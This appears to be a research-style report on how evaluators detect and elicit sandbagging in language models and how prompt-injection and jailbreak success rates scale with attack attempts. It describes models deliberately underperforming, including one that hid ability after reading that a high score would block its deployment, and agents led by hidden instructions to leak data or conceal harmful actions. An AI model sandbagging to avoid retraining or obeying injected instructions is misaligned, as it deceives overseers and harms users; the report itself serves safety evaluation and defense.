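It is hard to be sure how much knowledge a model retains after unlearning. With password-locked models, researchers can measure the hidden ability by supplying the password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password on programming, mathematics, code criticism and multiple-choice questions.

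For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred solutions, probably because a single letter contains so little information. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each area had its own password.

The quality of the solutions mattered more than their number. With solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their real ability. This is a problem for evaluators who want to test whether a model exceeds human experts, because there may be no one who can write good enough solutions.

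#### Why reinforcement learning needs a first success

If evaluators can't write good solutions but can recognise them, they can use reinforcement learning instead. In one method that Greenblatt and colleagues tested, the model answers 640 problems once each, and a program marks the answers right or wrong. The model then trains on the best 64 answers, and the cycle repeats 50 times. If no answer is right, the program picks 64 at random, so training reinforces nothing useful.

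So this kind of elicitation starts as repeated sampling. If p is 0.08% on every problem, as in the illustration, the first round has a 40% chance of including at least one success, and 50 rounds would almost certainly include several. If p is 0.001%, the chance is 0.6% in the first round and 27% over all 50. If p is one in a billion, the method would almost never produce a first success to train on. Once training has raised p, later rounds contain more successes and p can rise quickly, whereas sampling alone leaves p unchanged.

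The experiments fit this account. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which almost never solves such problems. It failed when the locked model produced random tokens from a fixed distribution.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a model might also be able to resist this kind of training. Even when the training works, a higher score doesn't prove that the model was hiding a capability, because reinforcement learning also makes an honest model's rare successes more frequent.

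Real sandbagging may be harder to undo than a password lock. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on a weaker model's imitations of good answers, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point. In a small artificial task, they found that models trained from scratch with a lock needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. They scored each problem on one answer at temperature 0, so their results don't show how often the locked models would have succeeded within thousands of attempts.

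### Sampling changes to the model instead of answers

Repeated sampling normally keeps the model fixed and varies the tokens it chooses. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) varied the model itself by adding small random numbers to its weights. This noise should make an honest model perform worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the hiding more than the ability being hidden.

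They gradually increased the noise, repeated this with five random draws, and divided the best accuracy they found by the accuracy without noise. This ratio ranged from 1.18 to 10.3 for models instructed to underperform, and from 1.00 to 1.14 for the same models answering honestly. A simple classifier based on the ratio was right 96% of the time on models it hadn't seen.

Honest models sometimes score slightly above 1 because the method keeps the best of many noisy results. The highest honest ratio (1.14) is close to the lowest sandbagging ratio (1.18), so a borderline result would be hard to interpret.

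To recover as much ability as possible, Tice and colleagues then fixed the amount of noise, tried up to 100 random draws, and kept the version of the model with the highest accuracy. The best accuracy kept rising up to 100 draws, with smaller gains as it approached the model's honest level. This is repeated sampling in which each attempt is a random change to the model, and an attempt succeeds if it disrupts the hiding. A practical advantage over sampling answers is that a successful change affects the whole test and gives the evaluator a version of the model that can answer further questions.

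In one case, Mistral Large was told to do its best on a mathematics test but found a developer's note saying that a high score would prevent its deployment. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right. Two versions with added noise got all 30 right, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model that solved each problem independently two-thirds of the time would get all 30 right only about once in 190,000 tries.

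Later tests were less encouraging. In the experiments by Taylor and colleagues, the average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they weren't. That difference is statistically significant but too small to classify a single model reliably. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tried noise on two password-locked Mistral models and reached only about 16% accuracy on each. Tice and colleagues had recovered much more from their two password-locked models, so whether noise works seems to depend on how the model learned to hide its ability.

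### Can testers spot a sandbagging model?

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a test in which the investigators did not know. One team prepared five models. Two of them performed worse than they could on at least one test unless the prompt contained a particular trigger. The other three were honest but had odd habits or other features meant to cause false alarms. A second team had to work out which models were hiding something.

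In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives their stated overall confidence that each model was sandbagging. A judgment counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an honest one. On the one test where Oak was sandbagging, their confidence was lower, at 75% in the first phase.

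| Model | Truth | Confidence, phase one | Confidence, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The testers were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have been right about two and a half on average. After the first phase, the testers wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. The confidence figures may be exaggerated, because the rules rewarded strong claims.

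Yew is the clearest example of a weak model that seemed to be hiding a capability. It was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so it seemed larger than it was. The testers expected more from it and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. Although they had an unmodified copy of the same small model for comparison, they estimated a 95% chance that Yew was sandbagging.

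Better prompts didn't separate sandbagging models from honest ones either. Many prompts, including some with no obvious connection to the task, improved honest models as much as sandbagging ones. The testers also struggled to run each combination of model, prompt and test often enough to tell a real improvement from chance, because there were so many combinations.

#### What one demonstration can do

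Training Cedar on a single correct solution from the same test raised its performance above the level that the password unlocked, which is how the testers caught it in the second phase. They ran out of time to try this on the test where Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak improved by about 35 percentage points.

But the password improved Oak's score on that test by only 13 points, so the rest of the gain came from something other than undoing the sandbagging. Honest models gained too, with Baobab improving by 10 points on difficult science questions and the unmodified Llama model by 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the solution contained a winning sequence of moves. The testers also kept the best-scoring version from many rounds of training,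 which tends to inflate every model's gains.

Training on one test and measuring performance on another helped with Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, but not with Oak, which underperformed on only one. So evaluators can't assume that training a model to stop sandbagging on a harmless task will also stop it from sandbagging on dangerous ones.

#### Elicitation is easier than detection

These results distinguish eliciting a capability from detecting that a model is hiding it. Elicitation succeeds if the model ends up showing its full ability, whatever held it back before. Detection requires establishing why the model performed badly, and it fails if honest models are wrongly identified as hiding ability.

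Suppose that one model in 100 is sandbagging, and that a large gain after one demonstration appears in 95% of sandbagging models and 20% of honest ones. Only about 5% of the models with a large gain would then be sandbagging, and the rest would be false alarms. These false alarms are harmless when the goal is elicitation, because an honest model's improved score is also a better measure of what it can do.

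Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the task they are evaluating, to remove any sandbagging, without waiting for proof of it. This is enough to decide whether a capability is too dangerous to release, but not to find out whether a developer cheated on a test or whether a model has learned to deceive its evaluators.

The recommendation is harder to follow for open-ended work such as research, where a correct solution to train on may not be available. The evidence for it also comes from only two sandbagging models in the main game, both based on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Taylor and colleagues warn that capabilities could be harder to elicit from models that sandbag because of their own goals than from password-locked models.

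### What evidence separates hiding from weakness?

Since the number of successes depends only on the product of ability and leak rate, an evaluator needs evidence that affects the two differently. The evaluator could look at how successes cluster. Suppose each attempt in the earlier illustration contains ten questions instead of one, and the model either tries on all of them or on none. It then gets at least five right in about one attempt in 1,000. An honest model that has a p of 0.08% on each question, independent of the others, would do so about once in 12 trillion attempts. A single such attempt would be strong evidence of hiding if an honest model's successes were independent. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because those successes can cluster too, for example if the model occasionally finds a method that works for all ten questions.

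Comparing success rates on easy and hard tasks can also help expose sandbagging. An honest model that solves a hard problem 0.08% of the time will usually solve easier ones much more often, while a model that makes a real effort in only one of every 1,000 attempts can't exceed 0.1% on any task. But this works only against crude sandbagging. In the auditing game, Cedar's scores across different tests gave the testers no reason for suspicion.

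#### Patterns in wrong answers

Clinical psychologists have a related test for patients who may be faking memory loss. A patient who guesses on a multiple-choice test will be right about as often as chance predicts, so one who is wrong much more often must know some of the answers to avoid them. On 100 questions with four options each, a person who guesses will get 10 or fewer right only about once in 7,300 tries.

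When the test is applied to language models, it has to cover many different questions. An honest model that has learned something false can give the same wrong answer to one question 1,000 times, so repeated failure on one question is not a sign of avoidance.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes a pilot study that looked for this pattern in three small models instructed to underperform. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject area scored significantly below chance. One model, Llama-3-8B, did get worse, but by favouring certain answer letters. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), gave the models 2,000 questions with ten options each, then rotated the options to test whether the preference was for the letters or for the answers beside them.

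The preference was largely for particular letters, regardless of the answers they labelled. When Llama-3-8B was sandbagging, it chose E 51.2% of the time with the original order and 49.9% after the rotation. Sandbagging lowered its accuracy from 38.0% to 21.7%, well above the 10% expected from guessing. It also lowered a measure of how evenly the model used the ten letters (1 if equally, 0 if it always chose the same one) from 0.97 to 0.68.

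The model's knowledge still affected its answers. It chose E 72.1% of the time when E was correct, compared with about 50% of the time overall. If it had ignored the content of the options, the two rates would have been about the same. By comparing them, an evaluator who knows the right answers can detect some of the knowledge that the lower score conceals.

This test takes few resources and needs no access to the model's weights, but the evidence comes from one small model that was explicitly told to sandbag. The two other models barely followed the instruction. Cacioli's planned test of individual questions was also inconclusive, because the model kept the same letter for only 37.3% of them after the rotation. Nobody knows yet how often honest models produce similar patterns under pressure, and a more capable model might choose its wrong answers more evenly.

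#### Looking and intervening inside the model

Evaluators with full access to a model can look for changes in how it works. Niyigaba and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that decide which earlier parts of the text to use at each step. They measured which heads varied together across 400 questions and sorted them into groups. They then compared four models answering honestly with the same models instructed to sandbag. Links between heads in the same group became rarer during sandbagging in all four models, under all four grouping methods.

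They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off the same number of random heads, while honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. When an intervention barely changes honest models' scores, a large gain in a suspected model's score is better evidence of hiding than a gain from training, which often improves honest models too.

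A second version of the method, which trains a small number of adjustments to those heads, reached about 52% on both password-locked Mistral models, compared with 16% for noise. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights reached only 28% and 18%, far less than in the other experiments with password-locked models. The multiple-choice format may be part of the reason, since such questions had needed hundreds of demonstrations in earlier work by Greenblatt and colleagues. Putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 58% and 51%, so the more elaborate method had no clear advantage here.

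*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that records a model's internal activity while it answers honestly and transfers that activity to the same model while it is sandbagging. The method needs only about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagged examples. The tests included 11 password-locked models and one that had learned through reinforcement learning to underperform when it saw signs of an evaluation.

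Both methods start by comparing honest and sandbagging behaviour. Researchers who built the lock or wrote the instruction can easily produce both kinds. An evaluator testing an unfamiliar model may not know when its behaviour is honest, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

#### Changing the reason to hide

*Propensities Please* (2026) avoids the problem by using harmless data-analysis questions, on which the model has no ordinary reason to hide its ability. Evaluators can therefore first measure how well the model really does. They then tell the model that the questions are a stand-in for a dangerous ability, falsifying research results. They also tell it that it has answered ten correctly so far, and that models that answer more than ten correctly will be retrained to remove the ability, which will make them much less capable in general.

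Repeated sampling is useful again here because the evaluator compares two success rates for the same model on the same task. If a model solves 80% of 100 questions normally and 50% of 100 similar ones after the warning, the difference is nearly five times its standard error. A lack of ability can't explain the drop, since the model has the same ability in both conditions. The evaluator would still have to check that a neutral message of the same length doesn't lower the score.

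A large drop shows that the model will sometimes sandbag, but not that it did so on any particular dangerous-capability test. If there is no drop, the result is also hard to interpret, because a model that doesn't believe the warning has no reason to underperform.

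## What query budgets do published safety tests use, and what do they find?

Published tests typically allow between one and 200 attempts at each target, and the results depend as much on what the testers measure as on how many attempts they allow. Published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, range from 0% to 63%. These rates could all be accurate, because the tests used different attacks and measured different things.

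Most of these tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The user is the victim of a prompt injection but is usually the attacker in a jailbreak. The chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds is calculated the same way for both.

### One model in five tests

Developers publish many of their safety results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. The first row below is from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The second, third and fourth rows come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 and a blog post from the same month, November 2025. The last row is from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt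 Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Attempts allowed | What counts as a success | What the rate measures | Result for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 10 or 100 | A breach such as leaking data or making a forbidden payment | Chance that at least one attempt works | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |
| Coding | 1 or 200 per scenario | The agent follows the hidden instruction | Chance that at least one attempt works | 0.3%, 10.0% |
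| Computer use | 1 or 200 per scenario | The agent follows the hidden instruction | Chance that at least one attempt works | 0%, 0% |
| Browser use | 100 per environment | A model judges that the attack worked | Share of attacks that work | 8.0%, or 1.4% with new safeguards |
| Public competition | About 12,000 in total | In most scenarios, a harmful action that the agent's reply conceals | Share of attempts that work | 0.5% |

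The coding and computer-use figures are for the model with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting. Without extended thinking, 200 attempts raised the success rate to 17.5% in coding and 28.6% in computer use.

The news site VentureBeat lists the 4.7% as a coding result, but Anthropic's own coding table gives 0.3% for one attempt. The 4.7% comes from a Gray Swan test that used only attacks already known to work on several models, selected from those made by thousands of expert testers. The coding test instead used Shade, an automated attacker, also from Gray Swan, that adapts as it goes.

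Measured success rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks. In the competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but most of those attempts used new, untested attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 53% against the most vulnerable model.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate grew much as it did in the 2024 jailbreak experiments. −log(success rate) fell as a power of the number of attempts, with an exponent of 0.45 between one and 10 attempts and 0.37 between 10 and 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of working, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time instead of 63%.

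### Why the browser result is not ASR@100

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes an attacker that tries and combines many known techniques, with 100 attempts in each environment. The 1.4% success rate is the share of individual attacks that worked, not the chance that the attacker succeeds within 100 attempts. The share of environments broken at least once could be far higher.

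Each result in Anthropic's chart comes from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. If there were 25 environments with 100 attacks each, the published rate of 1.4% would mean 35 successful attacks. The rate would be the same whether all 35 were in one environment (4% of the environments) or were spread across all 25.

Anthropic's testers counted only attacks that the model encountered. Models navigate websites differently, and some never reach the page with the hidden instruction. Counting those runs as failed attacks would make a model look safe merely because it didn't encounter them.

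The rate works well for comparing safeguards on the same test. Without them, the four models in the chart had rates between 8.0% and 13.8%. With the new safeguards, the rates fell to between 1.4% and 2.4%, and most of the difference between the models disappeared. The true rates may be slightly lower, because the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes counted failures as successes but missed almost no real successes.

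The browser test's 1.4% is a share of attacks and the coding test's 10.0% is a share of scenarios, so comparing them doesn't show that browsing is safer.

### What happens between one attempt and fifteen?

In 2026, Anthropic replaced the Gray Swan benchmark in its system cards because its models were scoring close to the maximum. The new benchmark, which Gray Swan built with several developers and government institutes, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action that it can't undo, such as sending out private data or deleting files. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within a given number of attempts. The last column of the table below shows what that chance would be if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

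| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if the risk were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

All three measured rates are lower than they would be if every case carried equal risk, so the risk must be concentrated in some cases. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even if the true single-attempt rate for Opus 5 were only 0.15%, equal risk would give 2.2% after 15 attempts.

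The Opus 5 results fit well with a simple example in which one of the 28 scenarios has a 5.6% chance of failure per attempt and the other 27 are perfectly safe. The overall failure rate would then be 0.2% for one attempt and 2.1% for 15. For Opus 4.8, three vulnerable scenarios with a 4.7% chance each would give 0.5% and 5.5%, which also fits well. Many other mixtures would fit too. In this one, the rate for Opus 5 could never exceed 3.6%, however many attempts were made, because only one of the 28 scenarios is vulnerable.

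Small differences between the most robust models may be due to chance. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, 0.2% is only about two successes, so the gap between Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2.6% within 15 attempts) is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is much too large to be due to chance. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

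Anthropic's models also ran without their additional safeguards, while the other companies' models ran through public services that may include some. This would tend to favour the other companies' models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, was at a disadvantage because it had been a target in the competition that supplied the attacks, so Anthropic warns that Gemini's results aren't directly comparable.

### Counting attempts and scenarios side by side

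For three other tests, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that worked and the number of scenarios broken at least once. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and 10 in browser use. The table shows results with extended thinking and without additional safeguards. The last column gives the number of broken scenarios to expect if each attempt succeeded independently at the reported rate.

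| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if the risk were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 19 |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 |
| Computer use | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 14 |
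| Browser use | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |
| Browser use | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 126 |
| Browser use | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 12 |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at nearly the same rate in coding (0.56% of attempts) and computer use (0.54%), but the attacker broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. All of the roughly 15 successful computer-use attempts were in that one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. Someone who saw only the overall rates would think the model was equally exposed in both settings.

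In coding and computer use, this clustering may reflect the attacker's learning as well as differences between scenarios. Once the attacker finds something that works in a scenario, it may keep using it. The Gray Swan benchmark is better evidence that scenarios differ, because its attacks were fixed in advance.

A safeguard can appear to help on one of the two measures and hurt on the other. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on the coding scenarios with and without probes, which inspect incoming material for hidden instructions. With the probes on, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The probes probably didn't make the model easier to attack. A scenario counts as broken after one success in 200 attempts, so a few lucky attempts can change the total.

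In browser use, Anthropic also tested its strongest safeguards, which combine probes with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 environments. By the 3/n rule, up to about 2.3% of similar environments could still be vulnerable to an attacker with ten attempts. The test did not directly measure what 200 attempts would do.

### What a public competition adds

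Dziemian and colleagues describe a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. After removing duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The organisers hid the models' names, which made it harder for participants to favour particular targets.

Success was harder to achieve than in most of the other tests. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and then give the user a reply that didn't reveal it. A program checked the action and a model judged the reply. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded. Unsubmitted attempts counted as failures, even if they might have passed.

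The choice of denominator therefore changes the headline figure by a factor of four, and counting broken scenarios instead of successful attempts changes it even more. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, in 0.5% of attempts, but participants still broke 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results (35%). Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often, in 8.5% of attempts, and participants broke all 37 scenarios.

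Participants chose their own targets, so the number of attempts per scenario was not fixed. Opus 4.5 faced about 320 per scenario on average, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The 35% is therefore not a measurement of ASR@320, and some of the unbroken scenarios may have been attacked much less than others.

Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks against each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. They counted every new attack that worked, even on a scenario someone had already broken, so their count can keep growing after the share of broken scenarios has levelled off. Their result is therefore consistent with the flattening curves in earlier sections.

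Participants' attempts weren't independent either. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Once someone discovers an attack like that, their next attempt is much more likely to succeed. The 44 benchmark attacks taken from successes against Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, so attempts against one model can produce attacks that work on another.

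Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks in a single exchange, because participants could see the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for. This is reasonable for the share of attempts that succeeded, but not for the number of scenarios broken, because participants could have broken more in a longer competition.

Some developers also pay outsiders to attack their models. AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* reports that Anthropic's public bug bounty had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June 2026, shortly before the company released Claude Fable 5. A total like this shows the overall effort, but not how many attempts the safeguards withstood for any one request.

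### Results that change with the attacker

The result of a 200-attempt test is hard to interpret without knowing who is making the attempts. In the computer-use test, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports that the success rate against its successor, Opus 4.6, was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, or 57.1% with 200 attempts and safeguards. In the later test of Opus 5, the attacker succeeded in one of 14 scenarios, or 7%.

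These figures jump and then fall, but much of the jump is more likely due to a change in the attacker than to Anthropic's models becoming easier to attack. After the 0% result, Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger attacks for this test.

Models can be safely compared only if they faced the same attacker, and even then the comparison can be unfair. For the coding test in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic attacked the newest models with Shade, which had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. If Opus 4.8 was one of those earlier models, its higher rate may partly reflect attacks developed against it.

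### Which developers report results by number of attempts?

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for repeated attempts, both for its own models and, through the Gray Swan benchmark, for some of its competitors' models. After the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, VentureBeat said in a headline that only one AI developer had published such numbers. VentureBeat's earlier comparison of Anthropic's models with OpenAI's GPT-5, o3 and o1 lists no published success rates for the OpenAI models at 100 or 200 attempts.

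OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for fixed jailbreaks, jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, and prompt injection. In its safety overview, OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison doesn't show how well either model would withstand 15 or 200 attempts.

For a smaller model, GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI reported a single robustness percentage for each kind of attack (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The model scored 99.99% against instructions that arrive directly and 97.13% against instructions hidden in outside material, which is a 2.87% failure rate for hidden instructions.

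If this is the average failure rate for one attempt, it sets limits on what repeated attempts could achieve. For an average single-attempt rate r and N independent attempts at each case,

$$r\;\le\;\text{ASR@}N\;\le\;1-(1-r)^N$$

For GPT-6 Sol, the attack success rate within 15 attempts could be between 2.9% and 35%. The lower limit applies if attacks always succeed in some cases and never in the rest, so that repetition adds nothing. The upper limit applies if every case has the same risk. An attacker who learns from failed attempts could exceed the upper limit.

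The 2.87% can't be compared directly with the 3.1% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored for one attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark, because the two tests used different attacks and scenarios. For the same reason, these figures don't show whether the newer model is better, or how GPT-6 Sol compares with Opus 5.

Anthropic doesn't report results by number of attempts for every test either. It tested whether Claude Code, its programming tool, helps with malicious requests by running each request ten times, but published only the average refusal rate, which was 89.00% for Opus 5. The share of malicious requests that Opus 5 failed to refuse at least once in ten attempts could therefore be anywhere between 11% and 69%. Anthropic could calculate the exact share without new tests by counting the requests that got through at least once.

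## How should a defender choose the query budget to plan for?

A defender can estimate an attacker's query budget from whichever resource runs out first, usually money, accounts or time. An attacker with $1,000 and 20 accounts might get about 1,000 attempts at a closely monitored model, but 100,000 if the provider never bans anyone. One attacker's budget understates the risk, because many people can attack the same model, learn from failures and share what works. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can limit the number of attempts.

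### What runs out first?

Suppose each attempt costs one cent, so $1,000 buys 100,000 attempts. Suppose also that each attempt has a 2% chance of leading to a ban and that the attacker can get 20 accounts. An account then lasts 50 attempts on average, so the accounts yield about 1,000 attempts. The smaller number is the budget:

$$N\approx\min\left(\frac{\text{money}}{\text{price per attempt}},\ \frac{\text{accounts}}{\text{ban chance per attempt}}\right)$$

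This attacker spends only $10 on attempts, so doubling the price per attempt would not change the query budget, but halving the number of accounts would halve it. The 1,000 attempts are an average, and about one such attacker in 20 would get 1,400 or more by luck.

To keep the chance of success below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the success rate per attempt, p, has to be below about one in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this by direct testing takes about 60,000 attempts without a success. If the provider didn't ban accounts, the attacker would have 100,000 attempts, p would have to be below one in two million, and the test would take about six million attempts. Bans therefore also reduce the number of attempts needed to check a safety claim by a factor of about 100.

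Bans work less well if the attacker can buy new accounts. Each attempt then costs, on average, its own price plus the chance of a ban times the price of a new account. If accounts cost $5 each, that is 11 cents per attempt, and $1,000 buys about 9,000 attempts. If they cost $50 each, it buys about 990. Identity checks can make accounts more expensive. Linking accounts can help even more. If the provider recognises that all 20 accounts belong to one person and closes them at the first detection, the attacker gets about 50 attempts in total.

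A rate limit doesn't cap the total number of attempts unless the attacker also has a deadline. At 100 attempts a day, an attacker gets 3,000 attempts in a month and 36,500 in a year.

For long agent runs, money may be the first limit on the number of attempts. In the test described earlier, one attempt by GPT-6 Astra to repair a security flaw cost $3.87, so $1,000 would buy only about 260 attempts.

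But $1,000 may be too low an assumption. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines even a novice attacker as someone with up to $30,000, which would buy three million attempts at one cent each. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000, but that is still less than half of the novice's budget.

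### Many attackers, and projects that need many answers

Suppose 1,000 people each make 1,000 attempts at a request, and each attempt has a 0.005% chance of success. Each person then has just under a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, so about 49 of them will succeed. To keep the chance of even one success across the whole group below 5%, the chance per attempt would have to be below one in 20 million. Confirming that by brute force would take about 60 million attempts without a success.

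Users also send different queries, each with its own p. Anthropic researchers define the aggregate risk as the chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful behaviour when each gets one answer:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\approx 1-e^{-(p_1+\cdots+p_n)}$$

The approximation holds when every p is small. The risk then depends on the sum of the p values, not on how they are spread across the queries. If each of a million queries has a p of one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. The chance is the same if 1,000 of the queries have a p of 0.1% and the other 999,000 are safe. In the second case, the defender could remove all the risk by fixing only those 1,000 queries.

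The risk to plan for depends on the harm. For fraudulent emails, the damage grows with the number of successes, so the defender needs to estimate that number. If one success could lead to mass deaths, the chance that anyone succeeds matters more, and the budget should include everyone's attempts.

An attacker's project may need many separate answers, which favours the defender. Suppose it needs ten, each with a p of 0.1%. An attacker who uses 1,000 attempts on one answer has a 63% chance of getting it, but only about a one in nine million chance of getting all ten with the same number of attempts. On average, the project takes 10,000 attempts. If the answers differ in difficulty, the hardest can take most of the attempts. For example, nine answers with a p of 1% and one with a p of 0.01% take 10,900 attempts on average, including 10,000 for the hardest.

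A universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most requests in a given area, removes this protection because the attacker only has to find it once and can then get the remaining answers with almost no extra effort.

### What bug bounties show about attackers who learn

Random sampling gives only a lower bound on what an attacker who learns from failed attempts can achieve, because Halder and colleagues found that strong attacks can change the growth in success rate from a slow power law to an exponential. Bug bounties are better evidence about these attackers because participants can study their failures.

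*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports bounty results for four versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate models or probes that check conversations for harmful content. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the eight questions, it got answers at least half as good as those from a model without safeguards.

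| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries sent | Queries per vulnerability | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last two systems look safer than the first, but the vulnerability counts are small. If the final version were as vulnerable as the previous generation, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about 15% of the time. The questions and bounty payments also changed between some of the tests.

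The 198,000 queries include those of everyone who failed, so a defender can't simply take that total as the number one attacker would need. All participants together spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, but the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find. At the average pace of 114 queries an hour, that is about 3,400 queries, which may be all a skilled or lucky attacker needs.

An earlier public challenge shows the same gap between individual and total effort. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chat interactions by 339 participants. That is an average of nearly 900 each, which is below the 1,000-attempt budget in the example. Four teams still passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

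Bounties can also miss the strongest attackers. Nobody in the bounty found a jailbreak that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort.

#### Patches that arrive during the attack

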